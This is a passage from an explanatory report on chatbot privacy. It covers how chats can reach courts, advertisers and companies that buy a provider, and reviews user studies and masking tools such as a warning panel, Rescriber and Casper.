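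Work product protection wouldn't cover all her chats anyway. One from last year, in which she mentioned breaking the boiler herself, wasn't preparation for a lawsuit. Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 order in the copyright case against OpenAI, which held that users don't have substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a chatbot and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. Under that reasoning, a conversation is unlikely to be safe from a court just because it is intimate.

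Several common precautions don't work well here. The agents found Heppner's documents in his home, so deleting the chats only from Claude wouldn't have kept them from the government. Replacing his name with a placeholder wouldn't have helped either, since the agents knew whose home they were searching. Routinely deleting old chats reduces what a court could later obtain, but deleting them once a case is likely can count as destroying evidence. Someone in legal trouble is better off talking to a lawyer first and asking whether to use a chatbot at all.

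### Advertisers

A provider that shows ads in its chatbot can give conversations to advertisers, or it can use the conversations itself to decide which ads to show. In the second case, the advertiser doesn't have to see anything, but someone who sees an ad for a product they have just discussed may assume that the advertiser read the chat.

OpenAI says that it doesn't sell users' data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. It can still use past chats to choose ads if personalisation and memory are on. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks policy changes, OpenAI changed its policy in May 2026 to let it share limited information with selected marketing partners, partly through cookies. OpenAI says it doesn't share the content of chats for marketing.

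An advertiser may still learn something. Suppose a company asks to show an ad for a special diet to people interested in digestive health. If Daniel clicks on the ad, the company knows that someone with his internet address probably has that interest. If he then buys something, the company also has his name.

As of August 2026, Google didn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promised to tell users clearly if that changed. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in October 2025 that it would start using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram that December. A person who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said that it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation this way, and that the change wouldn't initially apply in the EU or the UK.

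ChatGPT users can turn off ad personalisation, and they can turn off memory to stop past chats from influencing the ads. Neither setting limits what the provider stores, so the only reliable way to keep a company with an advertising business from knowing about an illness is not to mention it in a chat.

### A company that buys the provider

If a chatbot provider is sold, its new owner may gain access to users' past conversations. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters for entertainment and companionship, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer of such a company might want its users' chats, and TechSpot reported that November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to selling them.

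In early December, a buyer won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, though a court still had to approve the sale. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that users' data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

An adult who told one of these characters about a miserable marriage may never have considered that another company would get the conversation. In terms of contextual integrity, the sale changes the recipient years after the user decided what to share. Adult users could delete their chats or account before the transfer, subject to the company's retention rules, but only if they heard about the sale in time. Opting out of training wouldn't help, because the new owner gets the stored conversations.

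### Does it matter to people who is reading?

Tran and colleagues' scenario experiment seems to suggest that users don't care much who receives their chats. Participants rated uses of their chats 9,000 times on each of two scales, averaging 37.6 out of 100 for how appropriate the use was and 67.3 for how much it would concern them.

The table shows how some of the changes affected appropriateness. The 95% ranges follow from the published estimates and standard errors.

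| Change to the scenario | Effect, in points out of 100 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The user isn't told, instead of being asked for consent | −4.2 | −5.6 to −2.7 |
| The user is told but not asked | −0.4 | −1.8 to 1.0 |
| Identifying information stays in the chats | −2.0 | −3.2 to −0.9 |
| The chats aren't anonymous | −1.4 | −2.5 to −0.2 |
| A big technology company gets the chats, not a hospital | +1.3 | −0.8 to 3.4 |
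| An insurance company gets them, not a hospital | +0.3 | −1.9 to 2.5 |
| A government agency gets them, not a hospital | −0.2 | −2.4 to 1.9 |
| The purpose is personalised advertising, not a better experience with AI | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.6 |

Two of the published significance figures don't match these estimates. The paper reports a t value of −5.42 for telling users without asking them, but the estimate and its standard error imply about −0.5. It also reports a p value below 0.001 for anonymity, where about 0.02 would fit. The effect of anonymity is therefore less certain than the published p value suggests. Its effect on concern just missed the usual threshold for significance.

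With so many ratings, the study would have detected a large average preference for hospitals over insurers, but it might have missed a small one. The ranges for the recipients include differences of about two points in either direction. Participants seemed to mind identifying information staying in their chats by about the same amount. Tran and colleagues think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have reported false ones.

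Participants found the average scenario more concerning than not, so they clearly minded someone reading their chats. They may have objected to every recipient about equally, as Tran and colleagues suggest. That would make sense if they thought the harm was done once the chats left ChatGPT, or if they didn't believe a hospital would keep the chats private.

The wording could also have hidden a preference. Every scenario followed the same template, which put the recipient, its location and the purpose in the opening sentence. Consent, anonymity and identifying information each had a short sentence at the end, where someone reading the twentieth version would notice them more easily. Half the participants finished the survey in 17.5 minutes or less. Random combinations also produced some strange scenarios, such as a hospital using people's chats to fight terrorism, which may have led participants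 to stop taking the recipient seriously.

People name specific readers when they talk about their own lives. The mental health users interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues feared employers and insurers. One worried about job applications and another about loans. An insurer that might deny a claim because of what someone typed about their drinking is a much more specific threat than an unnamed "insurance company" that receives "all of your conversations."

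Participants could also have had strong preferences that cancelled out. If half of them trusted a government agency more than a technology company and rated it ten points higher, while the other half did the reverse, the average effect would be zero. The team's statistical model let participants differ in how they rated scenarios overall, but assumed that a change of recipient had the same effect on everyone. Tran and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether preferences cancelled out.

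## Whether warnings and privacy tools change what people believe and do

Users can't see what reviewers, courts or buyers do with a chat, but they can edit a message before sending it, and several research teams have built software that intervenes at that point. The ten computer science students used one such tool in their second session, after most had shown no sign of thinking about privacy in their first. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes what the students did with the tool, and the team's other paper compares their beliefs before and afterwards.

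### A panel that holds back the message

When a student pressed send, a program in the browser checked the message for six types of detail, such as names, addresses and social security numbers. If it found any, it held the message back and opened a panel beside the chat. From top to bottom, the panel contained:

- a warning that the message might contain sensitive information
- a list of the detected details, with a menu for replacing each one with a placeholder, a fake value or, for addresses and birth dates only, a vaguer value
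- buttons that led to the training opt-out and the memory setting
- answers to five common questions, such as how to think about sensitive information and who is responsible for protecting it
- a button to send the message

Students could find a detail in their text, mask all the details of one type at once, or undo a change. They could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged. A note under the list warned that some sensitive details might be missing from it.

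The researchers had deliberately left out health and financial details to see whether students would protect these on their own. If Daniel pasted in his letter about the boiler, a panel like this would list his name, his landlord's name and the street address, but not his Crohn's disease.

### What the students did

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues count nine of the ten students as having tried to send sensitive details. Of these nine, three masked everything the panel flagged, five masked some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth student, who only asked the chatbot to classify two emails, also sent flagged details without using the panel, so two of the ten students masked nothing.

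Four students also started deleting details by hand before sending a message, usually easily spotted ones at the top or bottom of a document. They started only after the panel had interrupted them at least once, so a warning about one message may have made them check the next.

One student who was normally happy to share names masked them because the panel made it easy. The panel also let students treat details of the same type differently within a message, for example by sharing the one exact address needed to plan a trip and hiding the others, but they never did.

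The panel also made the settings more visible. Eight students looked into the training opt-out or the memory setting, and five changed at least one of them. Nobody had done so in the first session.

Three students initially thought the panel had already masked the details it listed. A user who believes this and presses send gives the provider all of those details unmasked. Four students couldn't tell from the labels "retracting", "generalizing" and "faking" how the kinds of masking differed, though three of them worked it out by watching the text change. Two students found the repeated interruptions tedious.

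Half the students started with one set of tasks and half with the other, so a difference between the tasks can't explain why they protected more in the second session. Practice or suspicion could explain it, because every student had the panel in the second session and no comparison group did both sessions without it. But neither seems likely to explain the whole change, because nobody masked anything in the first session, and in the second the students mostly masked what the panel listed.

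### What they believed a week later

At least a week after the second session, the students again answered the question about how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues counted how many mentioned each method.

| Method | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving information out | 10 | 4 |
| Masking of any kind | 3 | 10 |
| Masking with a placeholder | 2 | 9 |
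| Masking with a fake value | 1 | 7 |
| Masking with a vaguer value | 0 | 2 |
| Opting out of training | 2 | 1 |
| Switching memory off | 0 | 2 |
| Temporary chats | 3 | Not counted |
| Deleting chat history | 2 | Not counted |

The second count covers only methods that the simulated chatbot offered. Students who had mentioned temporary chats or deletion may have mentioned them again, so the table doesn't show that they forgot about the settings.

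All ten students could now name at least one kind of masking, including the two who had masked nothing, so being able to name a method doesn't mean that someone will use it. Conversely, four students opted out of training during the session, but only one of them afterwards mentioned opting out.

Mentions of leaving information out fell from ten to four, but students may have thought the method too obvious to repeat rather than forgotten it. One had called it "kind of obvious" the first time. The fall would matter if they had come to see masking as a complete substitute, since a placeholder for an illness still reveals that there is one.

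The students may also have been repeating what they had read. One wrote, "I can retract the sensitive info or fake the data", using two of the panel's labels. Within a day of the second session, they had also answered a questionnaire about each part of the panel, which gave them another chance to memorise its options. Their answers are good evidence that they remembered the options for a week, but weaker evidence that they would mask details in their own chats, where no panel appears.

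Seven students, including both who had masked nothing, said the study had made them think more about privacy or be more careful. One said they had since removed or faked private details in their own prompts. The researchers did not check these claims against anyone's real chats.

The students' ideas of what counts as sensitive changed much less. The number who defined sensitivity by possible harm fell from seven to five, while the number who defined it by restricted access stayed at seven. The number who said that it depends on context rose from two to three. One student mentioned organisations' security measures beforehand, and a different student did afterwards.

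The result for identity is the most informative because the panel flagged mainly details that identify someone or help to contact them. If students had learned from the panel what is sensitive, more of them should have mentioned identity afterwards. Instead, the number who did fell from five to three, and all three had already mentioned it before the study.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues attribute the difference to how the students encountered each idea. The students practised masking during a task and could see whether it affected the answer. The explanations of sensitivity were in the common questions, which only two students opened and only one partly read. Another student skipped them because the panel seemed self-explanatory, and apparently expected them to be instructions for using it.

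The study therefore barely tested whether an explanation can change what someone considers sensitive. It did show that people may not open an explanation when they have a task to finish. After such a session, a user could know how to write a placeholder but still think to use it only for names.

### Rescriber, CLEAR and Casper

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets ChatGPT users replace personal details with placeholders or vaguer terms. OpenAI receives "[NAME1]", for example, instead of a real name. When ChatGPT replies, the extension puts the original details back on the user's screen. Users don't have to restore names by hand, a chore that had discouraged one of the students from using fake names.

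The team built one version with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that can run on a personal computer, and another with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. In 240 sample texts, the small model detected an average of 63% of the personal details and the large one detected 88%. Both were usually correct about what they flagged, but only the version with the small model avoids sending the original message to OpenAI.

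Twelve people in the United States tried both versions in online interviews planned for an hour, using a made-up task and a prompt of their own. They masked an average of 8.0 details per successful attempt with the large model and 4.1 with the small one. They rated the two versions about equally for protecting their information, and the team found no statistically significant differences. With twelve people, the team could easily have missed a moderate difference.

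All twelve participants were already worried about privacy in ChatGPT, and eleven said they had tried to limit what they shared. The results therefore give little idea of how someone who never thinks about privacy would use the tool. Participants also controlled a researcher's computer while the researcher watched, which could have made them more careful or more polite about the software.

The test of Rescriber gives slight evidence that people can learn what to protect as well as how. One participant saw the tool flag "polyvagal therapist", a type of therapist, and masked the phrase anyway when a later version missed it. Another was surprised to see a bookshop flagged, then realised that the area had few branches, so naming one gave away a location. Each change happened within a single interview, and Zhou and colleagues did not follow participants over time, although Malki and colleagues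 describe Rescriber's evaluations as longitudinal.

*CLEAR* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that detects sensitive information as the user writes, summarises the relevant parts of the provider's privacy policy, and uses a language model to describe what could go wrong. The tool puts this explanation in front of the user, whereas the students had to open theirs. The team tested it with ChatGPT and with Gemini in Gmail, and found that it improved users' understanding of data practices and risks. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that the study focused on short-term awareness and did not systematically check what users still knew later.

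*Casper* (2024) describes a more automated browser extension, which replaces identifying details with placeholders and warns about sensitive topics. It uses fixed rules, a machine-learning filter and a language model that runs in the browser. A topic warning could flag Daniel's illness, which the students' panel would miss.

The language model in *Casper* detected sensitive topics with 89.9% accuracy. Accuracy counts both the sensitive messages the model flagged and the other messages it correctly left unflagged, so we can't tell from it how many sensitive messages the model missed. It also measures only how well the software detects sensitive topics, and a user who receives a correct warning may still send the message.

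A fourth tool, Adanonymizer, addresses the problem that masking can make a chatbot's answers less useful. According to Malki and colleagues, it shows the trade-off between privacy and usefulness as a line graph, which users can explore until they find a balance they like.

### Relying on what the tool flags

Only one of the ten students looked for sensitive details beyond the panel's list, explaining that they were removing things they didn't expect the panel to catch. Four others noticed such details, including a bank account number and an insurance ID, or suspected that the text contained more, but none of them did anything about it. Two of the four had praised the note saying that the list might be incomplete, so a general disclaimer doesn't seem to be enough.

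Hadi Nezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that the students relied on the technology. But most of the students had protected nothing in the first session, when they had no panel, so the panel may have had no effect on their neglect of bank details. To show that a tool makes people careless, researchers would have to find that users send more unflagged details with it than without it.

Participants' ratings of Rescriber are better evidence of misplaced confidence. They felt similarly protected by its two versions, even though they masked about twice as many details with one as with the other. Zhou and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of privacy". Users can't see what a tool has missed, so they may take a short list of detected details to mean that they have shared little personal information.

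One Rescriber participant lost all trust in the tool after it missed something he expected it to find. Other participants realised that one version had missed details only because the other version flagged them. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users the results of several models. That could reduce overconfidence, but it would also give people more to read before every message.

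Flagging too much can also tire users. Participants in the Rescriber interviews tolerated false alarms much better than missed details, but they used the tool only briefly. The two students who grew tired of the panel had used it for only one session. Someone who sees the same warning many times a day may start dismissing it unread, but neither test lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

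Users also have to trust the extension, because it reads the message before they have removed anything. One participant in the Rescriber interviews worried about moving the privacy problem from ChatGPT to the extension. A tool that runs entirely on the user's device reduces this risk if it keeps the text there. Most users can't check whether it does, just as they can't check a provider's promises.

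### The cost to the answer

Users often keep details in a message because they fear a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues tested whether masking details makes answers worse by asking GPT-4o to compare answers to the original and masked versions of participants' prompts. A score of 3 meant the answers were equally good, and a lower score favoured the original. On content quality, the email, the thank-you letter and participants' own prompts averaged between 2.7 and 2.9, so masking lowered quality only slightly.

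Masking details did more harm to the responses when participants asked ChatGPT to analyse a table of data. They had masked an average of 30 details, and the content score fell to 2.4 with either version of the tool. A model can still draft a polite email when the recipient's name is replaced with "[NAME1]", but patterns are hard to find in a column of placeholders.

These scores are probably too favourable, because the team left out the nine of 58 attempts that had not satisfied participants. Vaguer terms could also change the meaning. For example, Rescriber suggested replacing "downtown Troy" with "State Park", and the participant refused.

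People aren't good at predicting how much removing personal details will worsen an answer. One woman removed health details from her prompt and expected a less thorough answer, but found it much like the answer to her original prompt. The comparison reassured her, but a user can make it only by also sending the unmasked message, which reveals the details they wanted to hide. Tests on made-up messages could let people make the same comparison without exposing real information.

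A chatbot could also help by asking for less information. In an example from Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, a student told a chatbot that they were about to share some emails for it to sort by sentiment. The chatbot could have asked for only the body of each email and suggested leaving out the senders' details. The student would then have had less to remove, but the provider would have to design its chatbot to collect less.

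### Who should carry the burden

Malki and colleagues asked their UK participants what could help protect privacy in chatbots. Sixty-seven emphasised things individuals can do, mostly sharing less. Forty-seven wanted more transparency, education or accountability from companies, and 37 suggested design changes.

Many of those who favoured individual strategies thought people were safe as long as they kept sensitive information to themselves. Withholding information is a sound way to protect a password, but it works less well when someone wants advice about an illness, or when a model can infer facts from an innocent remark.

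Those who wanted transparency often asked for shorter explanations and choices that were easier to notice. One suggested making opt-outs clearer when people start using a chatbot. Nine of the 47 called for public education, and sixteen wanted outside accountability, including laws that ban training on chats or require encryption. A ban on training would remove the risk of models memorising new chats. Encrypting messages on their way to the provider would add little, because providers already do this.

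Twenty-one of the design suggestions were for better settings. People wanted chats to delete themselves on a schedule, a way to change the training choice during a conversation, and access to any profile the company had made of them. Eleven suggestions were for warnings about sensitive information. Two of these resembled Rescriber or Casper, with software that would flag identifying details and either advise the user or remove the details automatically. The other five suggestions were for an anonymous private mode.

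These proposals reflect a disagreement about who should be responsible for protecting privacy. One side wants to give users more knowledge and better tools, because only they know what is sensitive to them and what a task requires. The GDPR already requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs, a principle called data minimisation. Zhou and colleagues argue that users should take part in data minimisation, since developers find it hard to predict what data a system will need. For example, Daniel knows that mentioning his illness strengthens his request for a quick repair and that naming his landlord doesn't, but OpenAI can't know this before he writes.

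This argument is strongest for what happens before a message leaves the device. Participants in the Rescriber interviews disagreed about how much health information to remove from the same thank-you letter, so a fixed rule would have suited some of them badly. Some also liked that the small model flagged height and weight, which were not on the researchers' list.

Others want safer defaults and legal duties for providers, because users can't see what happens to their messages after they send them. Malki and colleagues warn that relying on users to be vigilant can burden them unfairly. To protect themselves, users have to notice every sensitive detail in every message. Few of the study's participants had opted out of training, so a provider that kept it off unless users agreed to it would protect nearly all the others without their having to do anything.

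Protection that depends on people's own initiative also tends to reach those who are already engaged. In the UK survey, people who used several chatbots had about 18 times the odds of having opted out compared with people who used one. This estimate is very rough because only about 15 participants had opted out. Browser extensions have the same limitation because people have to know about them and install them. The eight volunteers who tested Rescriber on their own computers installed it using a manual, but they all needed recent Apple machines with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

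Better information may not answer this objection. Malki and colleagues want users to know how long companies keep chats and why a trained model is hard to correct, but they found that existing privacy policies don't achieve this. They also think it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to know which option protects them most. If people don't understand memorisation, they argue, it is doubtful that they can meaningfully consent to training.

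Leaving training off by default wouldn't stop a provider from storing chats or handing them to a court. A default also can't adjust to what each user wants to keep private, such as an address or a diagnosis. Legal duties can cover storage and review, but users still couldn't check whether a company complies, so an auditor or regulator would need to inspect its internal practices.

The students' results support giving providers most of the responsibility for what happens to users' data after they send a message. The panel helped the students change the messages, which they could see. It did much less to help them understand how the provider later uses their data, even though the settings and explanations were a click away. Ten students are too few to settle the question, but they were studying computer science, and people with less technical knowledge are unlikely to find this easier to understand.

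Some of the changes Malki and colleagues propose would show people, as they use a chatbot, how the provider handles their data. The chatbot could ask whether each conversation may be used for training, or let users exclude all chats about health. A deleted chat could move to a separate list of chats scheduled for permanent deletion, with an explanation of why the company is keeping it until then. Most of the participants who thought deletion was immediate would learn otherwise the first time they deleted a chat.
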